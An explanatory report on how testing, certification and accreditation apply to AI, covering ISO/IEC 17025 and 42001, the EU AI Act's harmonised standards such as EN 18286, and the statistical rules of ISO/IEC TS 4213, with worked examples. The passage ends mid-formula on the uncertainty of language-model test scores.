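# Standards, conformity assessment and accreditation in AI testing

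## How testing, certification and accreditation work

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Examples include lift inspections, factory quality certificates and laboratory tests on toys. The people who rely on the results, such as a parent buying a toy or a customs officer clearing a shipment, usually cannot see or repeat the work behind them. Industries and governments have therefore built a system in which laboratories follow agreed methods and independent bodies check that the laboratories are competent.

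Buyers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position as the customs officer, because they see a system's test score but usually cannot run the test themselves. Governments and standards bodies have begun to use the existing system of testing, certification and accreditation for AI, though people disagree about which part to use first. Each part is easiest to explain using a product unrelated to AI.

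### The chain of trust

A manufacturer wants to sell painted wooden trains in a country that limits the lead in toy paint. A testing laboratory scrapes paint off a sample train, measures the lead and reports the amount. A certifier reads the test reports, usually looks at the factory as well, and issues a certification, which is a formal statement that the trains meet a toy safety standard. An inspector may also look over a shipment at the port. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026), a notice from a US accreditation body, describes inspection bodies as organisations that examine products, processes, services or installations against defined requirements. Inspection tends to rely more on trained judgement than laboratory testing does.

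An accreditation body assesses laboratories, inspectors and certifiers rather than the products they check. It formally recognises each of them as competent and impartial for a defined list of tasks. People often confuse accreditation with certification, for example by calling a company with a quality-management certificate accredited when it is certified.

ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for the field, also sorts assessments by who carries them out. The manufacturer does first-party assessment when it tests its own trains. A retail chain that tests them before placing an order does second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the product. Third-party assessment is done by someone independent of both, and certification is always third-party. These labels don't indicate the quality of the work, since a manufacturer's laboratory may be better equipped than any outsider's.

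Each kind of body has its own international standard. European Accreditation, the network of Europe's national accreditation bodies, lists the standards for laboratories, inspectors, certifiers and proficiency-testing providers. APAC (2025), its Asia Pacific counterpart, gives the standard for accreditation bodies.

| Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
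| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems, meaning the way an organisation sets policy, handles risk and keeps records |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Providers of proficiency testing, who give several laboratories the same task and check their results against set criteria |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies |

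Some of these standards are changing. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to gain accreditation to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. A revision of ISO/IEC 17065 reached its final draft in the summer, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) took comments on it until 28 October. The current laboratory standard is still the edition that ISO (2017) published, which ISO confirmed in August 2023.

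Accreditation bodies check one another. Most countries have a national body, which belongs to a regional group. According to SECO's *The accreditation network*, a Swiss government guide, a team of experts from other countries evaluates whether a member body is competent, independent and in line with the standards. Bodies that pass this peer evaluation sign an agreement to recognise one another's accreditations. Authorities in South Korea or the United States can then accept a Swiss test report without ordering new tests.

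Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran accreditation at world level: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), for laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for certification. On 1 January 2026 they merged into a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, as it announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). The new body adopted the short name Global ACI in mid-April and brings together accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. One recognition arrangement replaces the two older ones. Accreditations from before the merger keep their recognition and the old marks stay valid during the transition, so the names ILAC and IAF will probably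 keep appearing on certificates for some time.

The arrangement binds the accreditation bodies that sign it, but not governments. A customs authority accepts a foreign report because its own rules allow it to, which is presumably why Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (April 2026) explains to regulators how to refer to the arrangement in regulations. Global ACI evaluates the regional groups and the regional groups evaluate their members, but there is no higher authority above these peers, so trust in the system depends on their willingness to find fault with each other.

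### What a laboratory must do under ISO/IEC 17025

ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), applies to organisations of any size that test, calibrate, or take samples for later testing or calibration. *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, NATA, covers the requirements clause by clause.

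The standard puts impartiality first and defines it as the presence of objectivity, meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or no longer harm the work. A laboratory must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, such as common ownership, shared staff, contracts or sales commissions, and must be able to show how it removes or reduces each one. It does not have to be independent of the manufacturer. The drafters took their definition from the standard for management-system certifiers and removed "independence" from its list of near-synonyms. The train company's own laboratory could therefore seek accreditation, and so could a commercial laboratory that earns most of its income from the train company, if it could show how it withstands the pressure. Anyone who wants a third-party result has to ask for that separately.

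The laboratory must write down what competence each function needs, then select, train, supervise, authorise and monitor staff accordingly. Authorisation is specific to the task, so a technician authorised to run the lead test needs separate authorisation to validate a new method or release a report.

Measurements must be traceable, meaning that each result is linked to an accepted reference by a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. For the lead test, the chain might run from the instrument, through a reference material with a certified lead content, to the International System of Units (SI). BIPM (2026), the intergovernmental bureau that maintains the SI, describes traceability as the main basis for confidence in measurement results. National measurement institutes from more than 100 countries take part in the mutual recognition arrangement that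 supports traceability. If a result cannot be linked to SI units, the laboratory must show that it is linked to another appropriate reference.

A laboratory that adopts a standard method must verify that it can achieve the performance the method requires. If it develops its own method, or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method by producing evidence that it suits its intended use. ISO gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which needs validation before it is used on human blood serum. The laboratory must record the requirements, the method's performance, the results and a statement that the method is valid for that use. If it later changes the method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again where necessary.

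No measurement is exact. *Understanding ISO/IEC 17025 Clauses 7.6 and 7.7*, a guide from the accreditation body PJLA, describes measurement uncertainty as an expression of the doubt in any result. Formally, it is the range of values that one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured. The laboratory must identify every significant contribution to this uncertainty, including sampling, since paint from one train may contain more lead than paint from the next. Where the nature of a test rules out a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must still estimate the uncertainty from theory or practical experience.

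A method can drift over time, so the laboratory also has to monitor its results. Internal checks can include running reference materials, repeating tests, retesting retained items, and testing blind samples, whose contents the analyst does not know. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible and appropriate, through proficiency testing or other interlaboratory comparisons. If the monitoring results fall outside limits set in advance, it has to act before wrong results reach a customer.

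The final step is the report, which must identify the method, the item, the dates of the work, any departure from the method and the person who authorised the report. It must state that the results relate only to the item tested. If the manufacturer chose and sent in the train, the report must add that the results apply to the sample as received, since the laboratory cannot know whether the manufacturer picked an unusually good one. The laboratory also keeps technical records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under conditions close to the original.

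Under this standard, information from a laboratory's work belongs to the customer and is confidential unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. For example, an accredited laboratory that finds too much lead in a sample has no duty under the standard to tell the public. This may surprise people from academic research.

### What accreditation covers

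An accreditation body assesses a laboratory for particular tests or services, and the resulting list is the laboratory's scope of accreditation. The laboratory must define and document the range of activities for which it claims to meet ISO/IEC 17025, and it may not include work that it regularly hands to outside providers. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in paint by one named method is not accredited to test flammability or lead in drinking water. Its staff may be very good at both, but the accreditation body has not assessed that work, so a careful buyer checks the scope before relying on the accreditation logo.

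The accreditation body vouches for the laboratory's competence at listed tasks and does not assess the train. The other common misreading is to treat accreditation as approval of the product. An accredited laboratory can issue a sound report showing that the train contains four times the legal limit of lead. A good result applies only to the train tested, not to the whole production line. A product certifier may make that wider claim, but has to support it with evidence beyond a single test.

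### A worked decision rule

Many reports state a pass or fail, which depends on how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty. The method it uses is called a decision rule. Unless the specification already contains one, the laboratory must agree the rule with the customer when it reviews the request, before testing begins. It must also consider the rule's risk of wrong passes and wrong fails, and state the rule in its report.

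Suppose a contract calls for an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to be at least 95% accurate. The laboratory runs it on 500 test items and it gets 480 right, which is 96%. If the items are a random draw from the kind of pictures that the classifier will meet in use, the standard error (how far such a score typically wanders from one draw to the next) is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 500) ≈ 0.0088, or about 0.88 percentage points.

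The one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below the score, at about 94.6%. The same classifier, with the same answers, therefore passes under a rule that ignores uncertainty and requires only that the score reach 95%, but fails if the lower bound must exceed 95%.

Two more correct answers, 482 instead of 480, would have raised the lower bound to just above 95%. A score of 96% would also be enough to pass under the stricter rule on a longer test of about 1,040 items.

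Neither rule is correct in general, because each trades one kind of mistake for another. A classifier with a true accuracy of 94% ought to fail, but it has about a one in five chance of passing the 500-item test if the laboratory ignores uncertainty, compared with about one in a hundred under the stricter rule. However, the stricter rule also fails a classifier with a true accuracy of 96% roughly six times in ten. A hospital buying the classifier would probably want the strict rule and the vendor the lenient one, which is a good reason to agree on the rule before either has seen the score.

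All these figures include only sampling error. They leave out the effects of wrong labels in the test set, test pictures that differ from those in actual use, and any variation in the program's answers between runs. A laboratory working to ISO/IEC 17025 would also have to consider these where they are significant, and could not present 0.88 points as the full uncertainty.

### Who writes the standards for AI

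ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, maintains the 17000 series of standards, which is not specific to any technology. Standards about AI come mainly from two other committees. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the joint information technology committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its work includes ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for organisations that build or use AI. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, drafts the harmonised standards intended to support the EU's AI Act.

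The Japanese Standards Association (JSA, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 42007 is in preparation as a basis for schemes that combine product certification with management-system certification, because AI systems keep learning and changing. A wooden train can already come from a factory with a certified management system and be tested for lead by an agreed method in a laboratory accredited to use it. For AI, these arrangements are still being developed, and proposals differ on whether to focus on certifying the organisation that builds or uses the system, standardising the test, or accrediting the evaluator who runs it.

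## Certifying the organisation through ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's harmonised standards

A laboratory's report covers only the item it tested, but an AI product may change every few weeks. Once a developer retrains a model, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to new data, the report describes a version that customers no longer use. Sending every version to an outside laboratory would be slow and expensive. Supporters of certifying the organisation instead argue that a company's procedures change more slowly than its models do. An auditor can check who decides that a model is ready for release, what evidence that person must see, and what happens when a customer reports a fault. If those procedures are sound, they should still work for next month's version.

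Certifying the organisation has other advantages besides speed. A test can find a fault, but someone has to be responsible for fixing it. Many harms also come from how people use a system. For example, a hospital might take a model that did well on X-rays of adults and use it on children. An audit of the hospital might reveal this, but no test of the original model would. Certifying the organisation is also cheaper for a company with dozens of AI systems, because one certificate can cover how it manages all of them.

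### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same layout as ISO's other management system standards. Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications. Clause 4 requires it to determine its own role (developer, user or both), who has a stake in its systems, and which parts of the business the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, in which the company assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, and assesses how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, in this case mainly job applicants. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and repeat the assessments at intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring,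 internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the company to correct what goes wrong.

Annex A adds 38 controls on matters such as data, the life cycle of an AI system, information for users, and relations with suppliers. A company may leave out controls that do not apply to it, but must justify each choice in a statement of applicability. One control requires the company to define how it will verify and validate its systems and what criteria it will use. The standard does not set those criteria. If the company decides that its software may misjudge one application in ten, and documents its reasons properly, the standard contains no error limit that an auditor could cite against that decision.

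A company can ask an outside certifier to audit its AI management system. The certifier works under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, and normally returns every year during a three-year cycle. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

After a pilot, BSI, a British standards and certification company, became the first body UKAS accredited to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS's announcement describes the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles". That is more than a management-system audit can support, because UKAS checks BSI and BSI checks the procedures of the company being audited, but the company itself checks the model.

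### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act is a law, in force since August 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to providers of high-risk systems, roughly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

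The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how these standards acquire legal effect.

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. It made its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025.
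2. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, who advise on the law but neither vote nor draft. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, normally followed by a formal vote of the national standards bodies.
3. The Commission reviews the finished standard against the Act and the request. Its checklist asks, among other things, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices.
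4. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Whoever follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that it covers.

In practice, the presumption means that an authority that doubts a provider's compliance has to disprove it, as the European Commission explains in its guide to the standards. A provider may show compliance without using the standards, but then has to make the whole case itself.

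For some systems, the standards also determine whether a third party must be involved in the assessment. Article 43 of the Act sets the assessment routes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal in July, postponed the original start dates of August 2026 and August 2027 for the high-risk requirements.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
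|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies cited harmonised standards or specifications issued by the Commission; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

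A notified body is an organisation that an EU country designates to carry out third-party assessments under an EU law. Most uses in Annex III will never need one. The maker of CV-sorting software, for example, checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the software conforms. If a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count as substantial. This exception is close to the argument for certifying organisations, because a regulator who accepts changes in advance relies on the provider to control them.

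### The first cited standard

The quality management system standard EN 18286:2026 was the first to complete the EU route. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The whole set of standards was originally due by April 2025, according to a JTC 21 presentation held by the Council of the EU.

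EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things. The standard does not establish whether the product meets Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated, because a provider that follows it can show that it has a procedure for testing accuracy but not that its system is accurate enough.

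An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. The European Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for that purpose because the two texts differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. ISO's management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, normally on the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a recruitment company could rationally tolerate a software fault that carries a small chance of a lawsuit from rejected applicants, even though the fault might cause those applicants to be unfairly rejected by every employer that uses the software. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of impacts on individuals, so the difference is one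 of purpose and emphasis, and companies can probably reuse much of the work they did for a certificate.

The Commission's request covers ten areas, which JTC 21 has divided among several projects.

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | JTC 21 project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | 18228 |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | 18284 and 18283 |
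| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | 18285 |

The October decision gave legal effect only to the first of these. Portail Qualité, the site of Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but these totals include reports and standards that have no role in the Act, such as one on the competence of AI ethicists. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, a standard adopted in late December would gain legal effect in March 2027, about eight months before providers have to comply.

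The gap matters most for biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only where cited standards cover the product requirements. A quality management standard does not cover them. Unless more standards are cited or the Commission issues specifications before December 2027, every provider of emotion recognition software will need a notified body. In February the Commission was not planning to write its own specifications, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

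### The dispute over how the standards are written

CEN and CENELEC changed the drafting process because of delays. In October 2025 their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, it will skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure and said that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft before the enquiry.

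Some of the committee's experts protested. The change weakens the enquiry, since a flaw found at that stage may not be corrected until the next edition, while the published text takes legal effect in the meantime. But the ordinary procedure had already missed its deadline, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope, which suggests that a faster timetable alone would not be enough to fix them.

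Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had already complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups.

The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus and that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would shut out the companies that build AI systems, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. It also cited a 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The results are behind a login,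 so outsiders cannot see how many experts answered or who counts as independent. The number of experts from each group is also weak evidence of who does the drafting.

The legal disagreement is about when the public right of access begins. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as applying only after a standard is cited, which would leave drafts and minutes confidential. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Her reading seems more careful than the Commission's, under which the public would gain access only after the debate over a standard's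 content had ended.

Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed their work meaningfully. She still encouraged it to use the means available to it to make their procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The underlying rules may also change. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation.

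### What good procedures can miss

Even if a standard is drafted openly, a sound management system is weak evidence of how a particular model behaves. Two companies can follow the same procedures, yet one can produce a good model and the other a bad one. A small experiment in Austria shows how people who rely on documents can miss a fault.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the software behind an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it as closely as they could, tested the copy, improved it and assessed it again.

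The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with an accuracy of about 54%, against the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common categories. Its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, which the reported accuracy did not show. The entropy of its outputs, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the categories, was 1.38. The maximum for four categories is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the model rated all four emotions as almost equally likely, even when it chose correctly. This may be partly because the team trained it with a method that rewards the relative sizes of the four outputs and ignores their overall scale. Whatever the cause, testing showed that the confidence figures were almost no help in deciding when to trust an answer.

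The team then added a third set of photographs, labelled the images by apparent gender, race and age, and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%, and the team concluded that the system now met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions. That conclusion shows the weakness of self-assessment, because accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46%. The team could not find more training photographs of older people and accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. It reported the figure openly and said that other uses would require a solution first, but a company with a launch date might disclose less.

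The experiment by Autischer and colleagues is only indirect evidence about ISO/IEC 42001, because they studied one small model and the Fraunhofer catalogue is used to assess an AI application rather than a company's management. Some of their findings support certifying the organisation. The original software's faults had stayed unfixed because nobody was maintaining it, and the missing information on age and race was a data management failure that a competent audit could have caught before any test. The team regards testing and documentation as complementary.

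Supporters of management-system certification can also answer the charge that certifying an organisation means ignoring the product, because a management system may itself require testing. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on verification and validation, and Article 17 of the AI Act requires procedures for testing before, during and after development. Where a notified body is involved, it examines the technical documentation as well as the quality management system, and must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

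EN 18286 does not specify which test to run or what score is good enough. Until the standard on accuracy and robustness is published, providers largely make those choices themselves. Two makers of emotion recognition software could both follow EN 18286 and report 68% accuracy, but if one tested on posed studio portraits and the other on blurred webcam images, their results would not be comparable.

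## Standardising the test, from ISO/IEC TS 4213 to the ISO/IEC 42119 series

The main reason to standardise the test is that a buyer could then compare those two emotion recognition systems, because both makers would have tested on the same images and counted errors in the same way. Without a common test, a developer can report a figure honestly and still leave outsiders with nothing to compare it to and no agreed procedure for checking it. The other approaches to AI assurance need a common test too. An auditor who finds that a company has a procedure for testing accuracy needs something to judge that procedure against. Accreditation bodies accredit laboratories to measure lead in paint by a named method, and would find it hard to accredit laboratories to test AI without similar named methods.

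Current practice for chatbots and similar systems is far from this. ISO/IEC's proposal for a new standard, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, describes the methods in use as "fragmented" and notes that model developers increasingly ask for standardisation.

### The rules in TS 4213

For a simpler kind of system, the rules already exist. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213, covers classifiers. Suppose a hospital wants to compare programs that flag suspicious moles in photographs. Under TS 4213 it would go through five steps:

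1. Determine the classification task, here "suspicious" or "harmless".
2. Specify the metrics that suit the task.
3. Conduct the evaluation, which includes writing a plan, setting up the hardware and software, and preparing the photographs.
4. Collect each program's answer for each photograph and analyse the answers.
5. Generate the results, together with other relevant information.

Most evaluators would probably do all this anyway, so the controls on how they do it matter more. Three of these controls use "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO documents, rather than "should", which marks a recommendation. Evaluators must test all the models in a comparison on the same data. The test data must not overlap with the training data. Developers must not use any information from the test set when they adjust hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. Breaking either of the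 last two rules tends to inflate the score.

Much of the rest of TS 4213 consists of recommendations. It warns about information leakage, in which a model gets help during the test that it won't have in use. Its example is a program that separates native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, the program can recognise the voice instead of the accent, even if no recording appears twice. A channel effect is a trace of how someone collected the data. If all the cat pictures are high-resolution and all the dog pictures are low-resolution, a classifier can score well from resolution alone.

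The test also needs a ground truth, the label that counts as correct for each item. ISO/IEC suggests checking how far the people who assign labels agree, for example with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. If two dermatologists each flag 50 of 1,000 photographs of moles, but never the same one, they agree on 90% of the photographs, yet their kappa is slightly below zero because they would agree about as often by chance.

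### Why accuracy can mislead

TS 4213 defines its basic metrics by counting four outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged moles that are suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious moles that the program flags. Suppose 950 of 1,000 moles are harmless. A program that always answers "harmless" gets 950 right, so its accuracy is 95%. Its recall is zero because it misses all 50 suspicious moles, and its precision is undefined because it flags nothing.

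A second program finds 40 of the 50 but also flags 60 harmless moles. Its accuracy is only 93%, its recall 80% and its precision 40%. Almost any doctor would prefer it, yet ranking by accuracy would put it below the program that flags nothing. TS 4213 suggests macro-averaged metrics for such cases, which give each category equal weight whatever its size. Averaged over the two categories, recall is 50% for the program that flags nothing and about 87% for the other.

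### Comparing 97.8% with 96.2%

The introduction to TS 4213 gives the example of a new model with 97.8% accuracy on a dataset where the best existing model reaches 96.2%. Whether the difference is meaningful depends on the number of test items and on which ones each model got wrong. The example gives neither. If both models answered the same 1,000 items, the new model made 22 errors and the existing model made 38. If they share 12 of these errors, only the new model got 10 items wrong, and only the existing model got another 26 wrong.

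McNemar's test, one of the significance tests in TS 4213, uses only the items on which one model was right and the other wrong. Without a continuity correction (a small adjustment for using whole-number counts), the statistic is

(26 − 10)² / (26 + 10) = 256 / 36 ≈ 7.1.

If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about eight times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.008). By the usual threshold of 0.05, the new model is better.

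The answer depends heavily on how many errors the models share. If they shared none, the statistic would fall to 256/60, or about 4.3, and p would rise to about 0.04. If the old model had also made all 22 of the new model's errors, the statistic would be 16 and p less than 0.0001. The two percentages are the same in every case, so a reader also needs the item-by-item results, which are comparable only if both models took the same test.

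A developer may also have made many comparisons and published the best one. With ten independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which TS 4213 also includes, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.005, so the new model's p-value of 0.008 no longer passes. To judge the 97.8% figure fairly, one must therefore know how many comparisons the developer ran, which is hard to find out unless a standard or a contract requires disclosure.

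### From classifiers to generative systems

TS 4213 is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing. Its successor, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will be a full International Standard. It extends the rules to programs that predict numbers, group similar items or recommend products. ISO/IEC registered the draft on 29 May 2026, and it remains a draft, so the 2022 text still applies. Neither version is designed for systems that write free text, where many different answers to one prompt might be acceptable.

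The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI goes further. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025), applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Testers list what could go wrong, rate each risk by likelihood and consequence, and choose tests accordingly. Part 2 adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual stages of software testing, and calls for repeating the model tests periodically once a system is in use. It also cautions that the ground truth in a dataset may not match the real world.

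Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), covers simulation, statistical evaluation, and mathematical proofs that a system has a given property. An annex deals with calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Austrian team found this error in its first emotion classifier. The final draft went to a vote in mid-2025 and then back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for formal approval on 6 February 2026, and the US standards institute ANSI was still selling it as a draft in August.

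Part 7, *Red teaming*, is at a much earlier stage. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and this part would give guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting such attacks on any type of AI. The project has been on the committee's programme since April 2025 and was still only an approved work item in late August 2026.

Part 8 is the most relevant to chatbots. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release issued on 20 April by the Singapore government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, presents it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, covering both benchmarking and red teaming. But the project began only in September 2025, and ISO/IEC lists it as a technical specification at the approved work item stage. A working group has prepared a draft.

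Singapore expects Part 8 to make results more reproducible and comparable, but the proposal is for a qualitative specification of what to cover and how to approach the evaluation, without figures such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could therefore use 50 prompts and another 5,000, and their results would be hard to compare even though both had followed Part 8. Leaving the numbers out is understandable, since the right number depends on the claim and the committee would struggle to keep a fixed one up to date. Red teaming is even harder to make comparable. A standard can probably make the reports alike, but not the attacks, because a good attacker changes tactics in response to each answer.

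### How far ISO/IEC 17025 fits a language model

A standard test still needs a competent laboratory to run it. ISO/IEC 17025 was written largely for physical measurement, and some of its requirements suit large language models (the kind of system behind a chatbot) better than others do. The last row of the table comes from TS 4213 and would apply to any laboratory using that specification.

| Requirement | What it would mean for a language model | Fit |
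|---|---|---|
| Competent, authorised staff | Separate authorisation to design a test, run it and release the report | Carries over |
| Technical records | Keeping the prompts, answers, settings and scoring code | Carries over |
| Comparison between laboratories | Several laboratories testing the same model on the same task | Carries over |
| Identification of the item tested | Naming the model version, its instructions, its tools and the date | Needs adapting |
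| Measurement uncertainty | Counting variation across prompts, runs and graders | Needs adapting |
| Method validation | Evidence that the test supports the claim in the report | Needs adapting |
| Traceability | A link to a reference that other laboratories share | No counterpart yet |
| No overlap with training data | Evidence that the model has not already learned the test | No counterpart yet for outsiders |

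AI has an advantage in comparisons between laboratories, because they can all test identical copies of a model if the developer releases it, whereas two paint samples always differ a little. The proposal for Part 8 mentions joint testing exercises that a network of national AI safety institutes held in November 2024 and February 2025. These exercises might be a starting point for regular proficiency testing.

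Traceability is harder. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, writes a measurement as

z = g(q, s, e) + ε,

where z is the observed signal, q the true quantity, s the state of the instrument, e the environment and ε the error. In a chatbot test, z would be the score and q the ability that someone wants to know about. The prompts and the grader belong to s, and the software settings to e. A chemist can calibrate the instrument against a sample with a certified lead content, so that q is known. Nobody can supply a chatbot with a certified amount of honesty.

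*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the concepts of metrology, the science of measurement, apply directly to medical AI, which "measures" the patient's state. The argument is convincing for a program that estimates blood pressure, because a doctor can check the estimate against a calibrated cuff, but less convincing for one that gives advice. A measurement institute could provide the kind of non-SI reference that ISO/IEC 17025 allows by keeping a frozen copy of a freely downloadable model, a fixed set of prompts and a published score. A laboratory that reproduced the score would have some evidence that its equipment worked, but would still not know what the score meant.

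Uncertainty needs new arithmetic more than new principles. If a laboratory asks n prompts and runs each one k times, the standard error of the average score is

√(B/n + W/(nk)),

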